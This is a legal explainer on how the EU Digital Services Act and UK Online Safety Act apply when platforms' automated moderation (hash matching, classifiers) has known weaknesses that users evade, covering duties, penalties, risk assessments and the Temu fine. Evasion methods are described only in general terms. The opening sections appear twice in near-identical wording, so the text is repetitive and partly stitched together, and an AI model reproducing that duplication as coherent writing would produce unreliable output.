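# Legal accountability for automated moderation systems that attackers can evade

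## Automated moderation, evasion and the laws that apply

Automated moderation is software that detects, removes, blocks, labels or demotes content on an online service with little or no human review. Social networks, marketplaces, games and messaging apps use it against illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images and fraud, and against material that their own rules forbid. Some users practise evasion, which means deliberately altering content or behaviour so that automated moderation fails to detect it. Platforms usually find out about at least some of this evasion. A known weakness is a kind of evasion that someone, such as a researcher, has reported to the platform, or that the platform has recorded or seen repeatedly.

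The two most relevant laws are the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, and the UK's *Online Safety Act* (2023), or OSA. The DSA is an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists it as in force, with a March 2026 correction that did not change the English text. The communications regulator Ofcom enforces the OSA. Neither law has a specific rule about known weaknesses in moderation systems. Both impose general duties, from which one must infer when a known weakness puts a platform in breach and when it makes the platform liable to a person injured by the content.

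### How the software finds content

Hash matching checks uploaded files against a list of hashes, short strings of bits that serve as fingerprints of known illegal images. An organization with the authority to judge, such as a child-protection hotline, confirms that an image is illegal and computes its hash. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes the file's hash in the same way and looks for it on the list. The platform never has to hold the illegal image, which helps a lot when possessing it is a crime.

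A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash encodes roughly what a picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same hash as the original. The software counts the bits that differ between two perceptual hashes and declares a match if the count is within a set limit. If the hashes have 256 bits and the limit is 30, two hashes that differ in 12 bits match, while the hashes of two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 bits and do not. Raising the limit catches more altered copies, but eventually also more innocent pictures that look similar.

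Hash matching can find only material that someone has already put on a list. Ofcom's first codes for illegal content recommend it to certain services for detecting known child sexual abuse images in public posts, alongside a similar tool that checks links against a list of illegal addresses (Ofcom, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology*, 2026). In May 2026 Ofcom finalised a measure on perceptual hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, according to its progress page (Ofcom, 2023, last updated July 2026).

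Platforms use classifiers to moderate content that nobody has seen before. Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled as breaking or not breaking a rule, and it learns to score how likely a new item is to break that rule, usually from 0 to 1. The platform picks a threshold, and the system acts on items that score above it.

Many systems use two thresholds and send posts that score between them to human reviewers. For example, a service with a million posts a day might remove anything scoring above 0.95 and send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person. That might remove 2,000 posts automatically and leave 6,000 for moderators to read. Lowering the bottom threshold to 0.4 might increase the queue to 25,000. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a staffing decision. It also involves a trade-off between precision (the share of removed items that did break the rule)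 and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught).

A classifier's score also differs from a legal judgement. Ofcom explains that, under the OSA, a provider should treat content as illegal when the relevant information reasonably available to it gives it "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content amounts to a relevant offence. A classifier given only one post, without the account's history or the surrounding conversation, may assign a high score without such grounds, or a low score to a post that would look clearly criminal in context.

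Neither law requires a person to review each removal. The DSA allows software to remove a post on its own if the platform tells the user that it used automation (Article 17). If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires online platforms to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, "and not solely on the basis of automated means". In the UK, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited detection technology against terrorism and child sexual abuse content, and the provider may comply by using the technology alone or alongside human moderators.

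This arrangement is lopsided when it comes to evasion. A user whose lawful post disappears has every reason to complain, and the complaint brings in a human being. A user whose illegal post slipped through keeps quiet. A person will look at that post only if it falls in the review band, which successful evasion tends to prevent, or if somebody else reports it. (The DSA does let the person who reported it complain if the platform decides to leave it up.)

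### How far large platforms rely on automation in 2026

Platforms automate moderation because of the volume of content. A service at the DSA's top tier has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If each user posted only one item a month and a moderator spent thirty seconds on each item, reviewing them all would take 375,000 hours a month, or about 2,300 people working full time. At ten items a month, it would take more than 23,000 people. Having humans review everything is impractical at that size, except at unusual services such as Wikipedia, which is in the same tier and depends largely on volunteer editors.

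Public data on the share of moderation done by software are published platform by platform, not as one overall percentage. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to the reports that very large platforms must publish at least every six months, which cover the accuracy and error rates of their automated systems. Until recently, each company chose its own format and categories. A common template took effect on 1 July 2025, the first harmonised reports came out in February 2026, and most of the services on the Commission's list published a second round in August.

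The Commission also runs the DSA Transparency Database, which has collected platforms' explanations of individual moderation decisions since September 2023. Each explanation must disclose whether the platform used automation to detect the content and whether it used automation in the decision. A figure for "automated moderation" may refer to either. For example, if software finds 95 of every 100 posts that a platform removes, and people make the final decision on 60 of them, detection is 95% automated but decisions are at most 40% automated.

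A more basic limit is that platforms write an explanation only when they restrict something. Content that evades the software and stays up produces no explanation, so the database can grow by billions of entries and still contain no evidence of a known weakness.

### Evasion in general terms

Attackers typically evade hash matching by altering a known illegal image or video enough that its fingerprint no longer falls within the matching limit, though a human viewer would still recognise it at once. They evade text classifiers by using substitute words or symbols that their group understands but that were absent from the model's training data. One operator can also use many fake accounts to post faster than reviewers can clear the queue, or to make a fringe item register as popular in the recommendation system.

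Classifiers make many mistakes on ordinary posts whose authors were not trying to hide anything, so a platform's high miss rate may reflect a bad classifier rather than evasion. Errors caused by evasion are not scattered at random, because people reuse and share disguises that work. A system that performed well on last year's test data can therefore fail nearly every time on one kind of content, while its average error rate may barely change.

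Platforms also learn about the three forms of evasion in different ways, which matters when a legal question depends on what the platform knew. For altered copies, the platform has the original fingerprint and can test how much alteration its system tolerates. For coded wording, it mostly has to wait for users, moderators or outside groups to explain the meaning. Fake accounts leave patterns in sign-up and activity data that only the platform can see. A company that says it did not know about a fake-account problem is therefore in a weaker position than one that had not yet learned a new slang term.

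The DSA addresses evasion directly in one place, Article 34(2). It requires very large platforms, as part of their risk assessments, to analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service", including inauthentic use and automated exploitation, affects the risks their service creates. That wording clearly covers fake accounts. It very likely also covers altered copies and coded wording, which the Article does not list, because both are deliberate attempts to defeat the platform's systems.

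### Three kinds of accountability

People often confuse three possible consequences of a known weakness. Suppose a platform has known for months that its classifier misses certain coded wording. Fraudsters use that wording to promote a fake investment, one post gets through, and a retired teacher loses £8,000.

A process duty concerns the platform's system, specifically whether the platform assessed the danger of fraud and responded adequately. The OSA's version, in section 10, requires proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content (the kinds Parliament ranked as most serious, including fraud), and systems designed to minimise the time such content stays up. The law firm EIP's *The Online Safety Bill* (2023), written days before the Bill became law, described the duties as operating at the level of systems rather than individual content. On that reading,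 the one post that reached the teacher is evidence about the system but not a breach on its own, and the months of inaction are much more damaging evidence.

If the platform breached a process duty, Ofcom, the European Commission or a national authority in the EU may impose a penalty. The teacher receives none of the money. The regulator can also act without a victim like the teacher, and can fine a platform whose fraud controls are plainly inadequate before anyone proves a loss.

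Liability to an injured person, here the teacher, concerns the particular post. The platform will first rely on the hosting exemption, under which a host is not liable for users' illegal content unless it knows of the content and fails to act quickly. The kind of knowledge matters because the platform knew that fraudsters' coded wording got past its classifier but may not have known that this post existed. Under Article 16(3) of the DSA, a sufficiently clear notice from a user gives the platform knowledge of the specific item identified, which is much narrower than knowledge of a pattern.

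The process duties are not entirely separate from private claims. Article 54 of the DSA gives users a right to seek compensation for loss that a platform caused by breaching its duties under the regulation. In principle, an injured person can therefore sue over a defective process without relying on the platform's liability for the post. How far claimants can use this right depends on the law of civil liability.

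Then there is the possibility that nothing follows, which I suspect a lot of commentary underrates, so it deserves spelling out.

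## Automated moderation, evasion and the laws that apply

Automated moderation is software that detects, removes, blocks, labels or demotes content on an online service with little or no human review. Social networks, marketplaces, games and messaging apps use it against illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images and fraud, and against material that their own rules forbid. Some users attempt evasion, which means deliberately altering content or behaviour so that automated moderation fails to detect it. Platforms usually find out about at least some of this evasion. A known weakness is a kind of evasion that someone has told the platform about, that the platform has recorded, or that it has seen repeatedly.

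The two most important laws here are the EU's *Digital Services Act* (DSA) and the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* (OSA). The DSA (European Parliament and Council, 2022) is a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists it as in force, with a March 2026 correction that does not change the English text. The communications regulator Ofcom enforces the OSA. Neither law has a specific rule about known weaknesses in moderation systems. Both impose general duties, and courts and regulators must work out from these when a known weakness puts a platform in breach and when it makes the platform liable to a person injured by the content.

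### How the software finds content

Hash matching checks uploaded files against a list of hashes of known illegal images. A hash is a short string of bits that serves as a fingerprint for a file. An organization with the authority to judge, such as a child-protection hotline, confirms that an image is illegal and computes its hash. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes that file's hash in the same way and looks for it on the list. The platform never has to hold the illegal image, which helps a lot when possessing it is a crime.

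The type of hash determines what counts as a match. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash encodes roughly what the picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same hash as the original. The software counts the bits that differ between two hashes and declares a match if the count is within a set limit. For example, if the hashes have 256 bits and the limit is 30, two hashes that differ in 12 bits match. The hashes of two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half their bits, or 128, which is well over the limit. Raising the limit catches more altered copies, but eventually also more innocent look-alikes.

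Hash matching can find only content that someone has already put on a list. Ofcom's first codes for illegal content recommend that certain services use it to detect known child sexual abuse images in public posts, along with a similar tool that checks links against a list of illegal addresses, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). Ofcom also finalised a measure in May 2026 on perceptual hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, according to its progress page (Ofcom, 2023, last updated July 2026).

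Platforms use classifiers to detect rule-breaking content that nobody has seen before. Engineers train a model on examples that people have labelled as breaking or not breaking a rule, and the model learns to score new items, usually between 0 and 1, by how likely they are to break that rule. The platform picks a threshold, and the system acts on items that score above it.

Many systems have two thresholds and send posts that score between them to human reviewers. For example, a service with a million posts a day might remove anything scoring above 0.95 and send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person. On a given day, that could mean 2,000 posts removed automatically and 6,000 sent to moderators. Lowering the bottom threshold to 0.4 might increase the moderators' queue to 25,000. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a staffing decision. It also involves a tradeoff between precision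 (the share of removed items that did break the rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught).

A classifier's score is also not a legal judgement. Ofcom explains that, under the OSA, a provider should treat content as illegal when it has "reasonable grounds to infer", from the relevant information reasonably available to it, that the content amounts to a relevant offence. A classifier that is given one post, without the account's history or the surrounding conversation, may give a high score on weaker grounds than that, or a low score to a post that would look plainly criminal in context.

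Neither the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) nor the UK's Online Safety Act requires a person to review each removal. Under the DSA, software may take down a post without human review, provided the platform tells the user that it used automation (Article 17). If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires online platforms to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, "and not solely on the basis of automated means". In the UK, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content, and the provider may comply by using the technology alone or together with human moderators.

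This arrangement is lopsided when it comes to evasion. A user whose lawful post disappears has every reason to complain, and the complaint brings in a human being. A user whose illegal post slipped through keeps quiet. A person will look at that post only if it falls in the review band, which successful evasion tends to prevent, or if somebody else reports it. (The DSA does let the person who reported it complain if the platform decides to leave it up.)

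### How far large platforms rely on automation in 2026

Large platforms automate moderation because they generally have too much content for people to review all of it. A service at the DSA's top tier has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If each user posted only one item a month and a moderator spent thirty seconds on each item, reviewing everything would take 375,000 hours a month, or about 2,300 people working full time. At ten items a month, it would take more than 23,000 people. Wikipedia, which is in the same tier, is an unusual exception that depends largely on volunteer editors.

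There is no single figure for how much moderation is automated, because the public data are published separately for each platform. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to the reports that very large platforms must publish at least every six months, which cover the accuracy and error rates of their automated systems. Until recently, these reports varied widely in format and categories. A common template took effect on 1 July 2025, and the first harmonised reports came out in February 2026. Most of the services on the Commission's list published a second round in August.

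The Commission also runs the DSA Transparency Database, which has collected platforms' explanations of individual moderation decisions since September 2023. In each explanation, the platform must disclose whether it used automation to detect the content and whether it used automation in the decision. A figure for "automated moderation" may refer to either. If software finds 95 of every 100 posts that a platform removes, and people make the final decision on 60 of the 100, then 95% of removals are automated by detection and 40% by decision.

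The database has a more basic limit for anyone interested in evasion. Platforms write an explanation only when they restrict something, so there is none for content that fooled the software and stayed up. The database can therefore omit a known weakness no matter how large it grows.

### Evasion in general terms

Attackers typically evade hash matching by altering a known illegal image or video until its fingerprint no longer falls within the matching limit, though a human viewer would still recognise it at once. Groups evade text classifiers by agreeing on substitute words or symbols that insiders understand but that were not in the model's training data. A single operator can also control many fake accounts, which post faster than reviewers can clear the queue or make a fringe item look popular to the recommendation system.

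Classifiers make many mistakes on ordinary posts whose authors weren't trying to hide anything, so a platform's high miss rate may be due to a bad classifier rather than evasion. Errors caused by evasion cluster, because people reuse and share a disguise once it works. A system that performed well on last year's test data can therefore fail nearly every time on one kind of content while its average error rate barely changes.

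Platforms also learn of these forms of evasion in different ways, which matters when a legal question depends on what the platform knew. A platform can test its hash matching on harmless pictures and measure how much a picture can be altered and still match. It mostly has to wait for users, moderators or outside groups to explain coded wording. Fake accounts leave patterns in sign-up and activity data that only the platform can see. A company that says it did not know about a fake-account problem is therefore in a weaker position than one that had not yet learned a new piece of slang.

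Article 34(2) of the DSA requires very large platforms, when they assess the risks their service creates, to analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service", including inauthentic use and automated exploitation, affects those risks. This provision clearly covers fake accounts. It very likely also covers altered copies and coded wording, although it does not list them, because both are deliberate attempts to defeat the platform's systems.

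### Three kinds of accountability

A known weakness might have three separate consequences, which people often confuse. Suppose fraudsters promote a fake investment in coded wording that the platform's classifier misses, and the platform has known about this weakness for months. One post gets through, and a retired teacher loses £8,000.

A process duty concerns the platform's system, including whether the platform assessed the danger of fraud and responded adequately. Section 10 of the OSA requires proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content (the kinds that Parliament ranked as most serious, including fraud), and systems designed to minimise the time such content stays up. According to EIP's *The Online Safety Bill* (2023), a law firm's note from days before the Bill became law, the duties essentially apply to systems and not to single items. On that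 reading, the post that reached the teacher is evidence about the system but not a breach on its own, and the months of inaction are much more damaging evidence.

If the platform breached a process duty, Ofcom, the European Commission or a national authority in the EU may impose a penalty, but the teacher receives none of the money. A platform whose fraud controls are plainly inadequate can face a fine before anyone proves a loss.

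Any liability to the teacher would concern that particular post. The platform will first rely on the hosting exemption, under which a host is not liable for users' illegal content unless it knows of the content and fails to act quickly. The kind of knowledge matters here, because the platform knew that this wording got past its classifier but may not have known that this post existed. Under Article 16(3) of the DSA, a sufficiently clear notice from a user gives the platform knowledge of the specific item it identifies, which is much narrower than knowledge of a pattern.

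The separation between process duties and liability for content is incomplete. Article 54 of the DSA gives users a right to seek compensation for loss caused by a platform's breach of its duties under the regulation. In principle, an injured user can sue over a defective process without proving that the platform is liable for the post.

A platform may know that its moderation tools have a weakness and still be within the law. Both the DSA and the OSA require proportionate effort, and Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general obligation on hosts to monitor everything they store. A platform that learns of a way to disguise banned content may therefore comply if it weighs the danger, adjusts its tools in reasonable time and acts on the reports it receives. But both laws also require measures to be effective. Article 35 of the DSA requires mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate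 and effective", and section 10 of the OSA requires providers to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks they have identified. When attackers reopen a gap as fast as the platform closes it, a measure can be everything one could reasonably expect of a company and still not be effective for long. Many of the hard cases will depend on whether "effective" requires results or only describes what the measures must aim at.

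### Who owes what

The DSA adds duties as a service becomes more public and then as it becomes very large. Each DSA tier in the table also carries the duties in the rows above it. The OSA puts its main duties about illegal content on every search service and every user-to-user service (one where users can encounter what other users post). It adds more duties where children are likely to be present, and further duties for the services in Ofcom's *Register of categorised services and list emerging category 1 services*, published on 10 July 2026.

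| Law and tier | Who is in it | Main duties that bear on automated moderation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: all intermediaries | Network operators, caching services, hosts | Describe moderation tools in the terms of service; enforce the terms diligently; report yearly on automated tools and their error rates (micro and small firms need not report) | 6% of annual worldwide turnover |
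| DSA: hosts | Services that store users' content | Run a channel for notices of illegal content; decide on notices diligently; give users reasons for restrictions, including any use of automation | 6%, as above |
| DSA: online platforms | Hosts that also spread content to the public, except micro and small firms | Supervise complaint decisions with qualified staff; give priority to trusted flaggers; suspend frequent posters of manifestly illegal content; protect minors | 6%, as above |
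| DSA: very large online platforms | At least 45 million monthly EU users and a Commission designation | Assess systemic risks yearly, manipulation included; mitigate them; undergo yearly independent audits; report every six months; give regulators and vetted researchers data | 6%, as above |
| OSA: all user-to-user services | Any such service with links to the UK, apart from exempt kinds | Assess illegal content risks; take proportionate measures to prevent and remove illegal content; handle reports and complaints; keep records | The greater of £18 million and 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue |
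| OSA: all search services | As above, for search engines | Assess risks; minimise the risk that users encounter priority illegal content, and other illegal content the provider knows about, in results | As above |
| OSA: child-accessed services | User-to-user and search services that children are likely to use | Assess risks to children by age group; protect them with proportionate measures | As above |
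| OSA: Category 1 | Over 34 million monthly UK users and a recommender system, or over 7 million with a recommender and a sharing function (11 services) | Publish summaries of risk assessments; enforce the terms consistently; offer adults content controls; safeguard journalism; publish transparency reports | As above |
| OSA: Category 2A | Search engines with over 7 million monthly UK users, apart from some specialised ones (4 services) | Publish summaries of risk assessments; tackle fraudulent advertising; publish transparency reports | As above |
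| OSA: Category 2B | Over 3 million monthly UK users and direct messaging (24 services) | Publish transparency reports | As above |

The DSA uses the EU definition of a small enterprise, which is one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The Commission's overview of the DSA describes yearly reporting as a duty on all intermediaries and omits the small-firm exemption, so the exemption is easy to miss. It does not cover the notice channel or the duty to give reasons, which apply to hosts of every size.

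The EU and the UK place some services in different tiers. Wikipedia files reports as a very large platform in the EU, but in the UK it is only on Ofcom's list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which carries no extra duties. Discord is in Category 2B in the UK and does not appear among the very large platforms that file reports with the EU.

For known weaknesses, the more important difference is which platforms have the relevant duty under each law. The DSA explicitly requires only top-tier platforms to consider manipulation, so a platform with 40 million EU users has no general obligation to assess how people evade its systems. In the UK, even the smallest regulated forum must assess illegal content risks and keep that assessment up to date. Category 1 status adds rather little here, since most of its extra duties concern transparency, user choice and the protection of speech. One exception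 is the duty to act consistently with published terms. Lawyers at Covington, writing on LexBlog in 2026, report that Ofcom's draft guidance suggests balancing precision and recall and testing the technology against benchmarks, so that automated decisions match the written rules. Ofcom expects to finalise that guidance by mid-2027.

The DSA's reporting duties have applied to intermediaries generally since 17 February 2024, while the UK's first illegal content codes came into force on 17 March 2025. By mid-2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into nearly 100 services. The categorised services will publish their first transparency reports in 2027.

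The DSA's 6% penalty ceiling shrinks with the company, while the OSA's never falls below £18 million. The OSA's 10% figure takes over only once qualifying revenue passes £180 million. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) explains that qualifying revenue covers only a firm's global revenue from the relevant parts of its regulated services. Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also requires any penalty to be appropriate and proportionate to the failure, so an £18 million fine against a hobby site is unlikely. Under the DSA, the Commission may fine a very large platform only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A platform that had received many reports of the same weakness would presumably struggle to argue that its infringement was neither.

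### One classifier, three services

Three services buy the same fraud classifier from one vendor. The vendor writes to all three to say that a certain style of coded wording now gets fake investment offers past the model, and that a fix will take months.

The smallest is a forum for vintage motorcycles with six staff, £300,000 in annual revenue and enough members in Germany for the DSA to apply. As a host under the DSA, it must run a notice channel, deal with notices diligently, explain its removals and enforce its terms with care, but it does not have to produce a risk assessment or a yearly report. The vendor's letter triggers no specific DSA duty. The letter matters more under the OSA, because the forum must keep its risk assessment up to date and take proportionate measures. Under section 10, what is proportionate depends partly on the provider's size and capacity. Asking volunteer moderators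 to watch the classifieds board for the new wording might well be enough, but filing the letter unread probably would not be. The forum's maximum fine is £18,000 under the DSA and £18 million under the OSA.

The second service is a chat app with 150 staff, £60 million in revenue, 9 million monthly users in the EU and 4 million in the UK, many of them teenagers. It has all the forum's duties and several more. Every year it must publish indicators of its automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and a figure measured before the vendor's letter may now overstate the system's accuracy. If a user reports a scam post and the app wrongly leaves it up, the user can complain, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. The DSA and the OSA both require the app to protect its younger users, and those duties become relevant if the same coded style starts to hide other harmful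 material. The app is in Category 2B because of its direct messaging and its number of UK users. The maximum fines are £3.6 million under the DSA and £18 million under the OSA, since 10% of its revenue is only £6 million.

The largest is a social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU, 25 million in the UK, a recommender system, a share button and £10 billion in revenue. It is a very large platform in the EU and a Category 1 service in the UK. The letter is relevant to nearly all of its duties. Coded wording that defeats its fraud classifier belongs in its next systemic risk assessment, and the company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. It must also mitigate the risk, and the DSA lists testing and adapting algorithmic systems as one way to do so. An independent auditor will examine whether it did. The Commission can require the company to explain the classifier's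 design, logic and testing, and having bought the classifier from a vendor is unlikely to be an acceptable excuse for failing to do so. The maximum fine is £600 million under the DSA and, if all of the company's revenue qualifies, £1 billion under the OSA.

Both laws place these duties on the provider of the service, so none of them moves to the vendor. However, Article 51 of the DSA lets national regulators require information from other businesses that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, which can include the vendor. A regulator may therefore obtain the vendor's copy of the letter even if the platform has lost its own.

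## Assessing the risk that users will evade moderation

All three companies in that example must record the vendor's warning in their illegal content risk assessments under the OSA, and the social network must also record it in its systemic risk assessment under the DSA. These documents are the obvious starting point for a regulator who wants to know what a platform knew about evasion and when.

### Article 34 of the DSA, step by step

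The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services. The first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, and further assessments are due at least once a year. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being. Each assessment must be specific to the service and proportionate to the risks, taking into account their severity and probability. A moderation gap that lets through a few dozen abuse images can therefore deserve more space in the assessment than one that lets through thousands of adverts for counterfeit handbags.

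A company must also carry out an assessment before it deploys any functionality that is "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Suppose the social network plans to add live video. Its hash lists contain fingerprints of old recordings, and its text classifier gets a transcript only after the speaker has finished, so the company must assess the risk that a fraudster whose posts are caught in the ordinary feed will go live instead.

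It is less clear whether a change to the moderation system itself triggers this duty. Retiring a classifier may not count as a new "functionality", although it might raise the risk more than most new features would. A newly discovered weakness does not trigger the duty. On a strict reading, a platform that finishes its assessment in August and receives the vendor's letter in September could wait until the following August to record the weakness.

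That reading helps the platform less than it seems to, because Article 35 requires platforms to mitigate the specific risks identified under Article 34. If a platform wrote in its August assessment that fraudsters adapt their wording to get past its classifiers, it already has to mitigate that risk in September. A platform that left evasion out has a slightly better technical argument in September, but it will find it much harder to argue that its August assessment was diligent.

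Article 34(2) then requires the company to consider how five features of its service influence the risks. Four are its recommender and similar algorithms, its terms of service and their enforcement, its advertising systems, and its data practices. The other, as quoted in Prighter's *Article 34*, is "their content moderation systems". The company therefore has to treat its own classifier as a possible source of risk, both when it misses illegal posts and when it removes lawful ones.

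The company must also analyse "whether and how" intentional manipulation influences each risk it has already identified, rather than treat manipulation as a fifth group of risks. This means going back through the list and asking what changes for fraud, terrorist content or hate speech when people try to get past the controls. One general paragraph about bad actors is not enough. The assessment must also take regional and linguistic aspects into account. This is especially relevant to coded wording, which depends heavily on region and language.

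The company sends the finished assessment to the Commission and its national regulator, has an independent auditor check it, and publishes a version. Article 42(5) lets the company cut from the public version anything that might cause "significant vulnerabilities for the security of its service", if it gives the regulators the full text and its reasons for the cuts. The danger of tipping off attackers therefore justifies redacting a weakness from the public version, but not omitting it from the assessment.

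### The UK's "suitable and sufficient" assessment

Section 9 of the OSA requires every regulated user-to-user service to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" illegal content risk assessment, and section 26 puts a similar duty on search services. The OSA does not define "suitable and sufficient", a phrase also used in British workplace safety law, but section 9 lists what the provider must take into account. The list includes the user base, the likelihood that users will encounter each kind of priority illegal content, the effect of algorithms and of how fast content spreads, the chance that somebody will use the service to commit a priority offence, and the different ways people use the service. The provider must also consider how the service's design and operation raise or lower the risk, including its use of "proactive technology", the OSA's term for tools such as classifiers and hash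 matching.

Unlike Article 34, section 9 does not mention manipulation, but it is hard to see how a provider could assess everything on the section's list without considering it. How far a classifier lowers the risk of fraud, for example, depends on how many fraudsters have learned to get around it.

Under Ofcom's guidance, a provider considers each of 17 kinds of priority illegal content, rates the risk of each as high, medium, low or negligible, chooses and records its safety measures, and keeps the result under review. Ofcom expects every provider to use basic evidence such as user complaints, and larger or riskier services to add evidence such as product tests and the results of their moderation systems.

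The updating duty is wider than the DSA's. A provider must take appropriate steps to keep the assessment up to date, including when Ofcom significantly changes its published risk profile for that kind of service. It must also assess the effects of any significant change to the service's design or operation before making it. Replacing human reviewers with a classifier, or raising a threshold far enough to halve the review queue, is quite plausibly a significant change in operation even though it adds no new function. The duty to keep the assessment up to date has no fixed schedule, so a letter that arrives in September matters as soon as it arrives. Ofcom also recommends a review at least once a year.

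Section 23 requires the provider to keep an easily understood written record of every aspect of the assessment, including how it carried out the assessment and what it found. Category 1 services must also send Ofcom a full copy. For evasion, the explanation of how the provider reached its conclusion is probably more useful than the conclusion itself, because Ofcom cannot tell from an unexplained rating of "low" whether the provider examined the risk.

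### Ofcom's review of the first round

Services that were already operating had until 16 March 2025 to finish their first illegal content risk assessments. Ofcom published a review of 104 assessments on 4 December 2025. Of these, 69 named no individual responsible for the work, although Ofcom's guidance recommends naming one.

According to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025), a summary by the trade association techUK, many providers gave little detail on how their moderation systems work or how they test them, and several did not explain how they would monitor their measures over time. A provider that never tests its classifier will learn of a weakness that lets users evade it only when an outsider reports it, and by then many people may have seen the content.

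Ofcom also doubted providers' assessments of their own safety. No service in scope had rated itself high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, and Ofcom suggested that some providers had weak justifications for their low or negligible ratings. Where the evidence is inconclusive, it wants providers to take a precautionary approach. Removal data omit whatever got through, so they would look much the same whether or not evasion was happening. On Ofcom's approach, a provider that sees no evidence of evasion in those data shouldn't rate its risk as low without some independent check.

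Ofcom later pressed Snapchat to redo its assessment. An inadequate assessment is itself a breach of section 9, so Ofcom can do this without first finding illegal posts that the old assessment failed to anticipate. Section 10 requires a provider to mitigate the risks identified in its most recent assessment, so the provider must also address any weakness that appears only in the revised assessment.

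### The Temu fine

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site. The decision, which concerns chargers and baby toys, contains the most detailed official criticism of a risk assessment so far. It was the second DSA fine, after one of €120 million against X in December 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about risks in online retail instead of specific evidence about its own service, "including public reports and testing". It seriously underestimated how often EU consumers were likely to encounter illegal items. It also did not properly assess how its recommender systems and affiliated influencers promoting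 its products could spread those items.

The evidence on exposure came largely from products that an independent organisation bought and tested on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities supported these findings. The results are not an estimate of how much of Temu's whole catalogue is illegal, because the testers chose particular categories and the Commission's announcement gives no percentages. They were enough, however, to contradict Temu's own estimate.

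Temu responded to the decision with an action plan, which the Commission accepted on 26 October. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) describes it as a promise of stronger action. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists five parts. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, use "reliable metrics" to see whether its measures reduce them, assess the limits of its content moderation, and examine its recommender systems. It will also look at "intentional manipulation and amplification" of illegal items, for example by sellers who use Temu's own features to promote them. The faults that the Commission announced in May did not mention manipulation by name, so its inclusion in the plan suggests fairly strongly that the Commission expects an adequate assessment to cover it. Temu has four months to produce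 an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) objects that the duty is vaguely defined and relies on "self-incrimination", because a platform must report why its service is dangerous and what it is doing about that, then wait to hear whether it has done enough. The duty is uncertain, but Temu was fined for underestimating the danger, which suggests that a platform can't avoid this problem by writing less. The firm also notes that Temu could appeal to the EU's General Court, as X has done over its fine. A judgment there might settle how much detail "diligently" requires.

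### From chargers to classifiers

Most of the reasoning about Temu's evidence also applies to social networks. A network that writes "coded language is a challenge across the industry" makes the same mistake as a marketplace that relies on retail statistics. If researchers have published a report showing that the network's classifier misses a certain style of wording, the assessment should address it because it concerns the network's own service. Exposure also matters more than removals, since a platform may delete a million fraudulent posts a month and still underestimate how many its users encounter.

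The Commission's later findings on Temu also apply to moderation, though they are only provisional. On 17 November 2026 it preliminarily found that Temu's mitigation measures were inadequate as well, citing ineffective product checks, "a weak content moderation system" and an ineffective sanction system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu may contest these findings before any decision. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu itself had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk categories, yet did not give them priority in physical checks. On the Commission's provisional view, Temu had therefore failed to act on a risk it had recorded, which is comparable to leaving a known weakness in a moderation system unaddressed.

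According to FinWave Japan's *欧州委員会、TemuがDSAに違反と暫定判断、違法製品の拡散防止策にも不備と指摘* (2026), a Japanese news report, Temu's moderation appears to focus more on the information attached to a listing and on compliance with Temu's own terms than on whether the product is safe. Similarly, a classifier trained on posts that broke a platform's own rules may detect such posts very well and still be poor at finding illegal content. The Commission also objects that Temu penalises individual shops and not the trader behind them, so a trader with several shops can lose one and keep selling through the others, a problem that also arises in moderating fake accounts.

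Other parts of the case don't transfer:

- A charger passes or fails a safety test. Whether a post is illegal often depends on context, and two trained reviewers may disagree, so an estimate of what gets through a classifier has a soft edge that the charger results lack.
- Anyone may buy a baby toy and send it to a laboratory. Nobody may upload child sexual abuse images to see whether a platform catches them, so testers there have to use harmless stand-ins, which say little about what offenders are really doing.
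- An unsafe charger stays unsafe. Coded wording changes once it stops working, so a catch rate that a platform measured in March may be useless by June.
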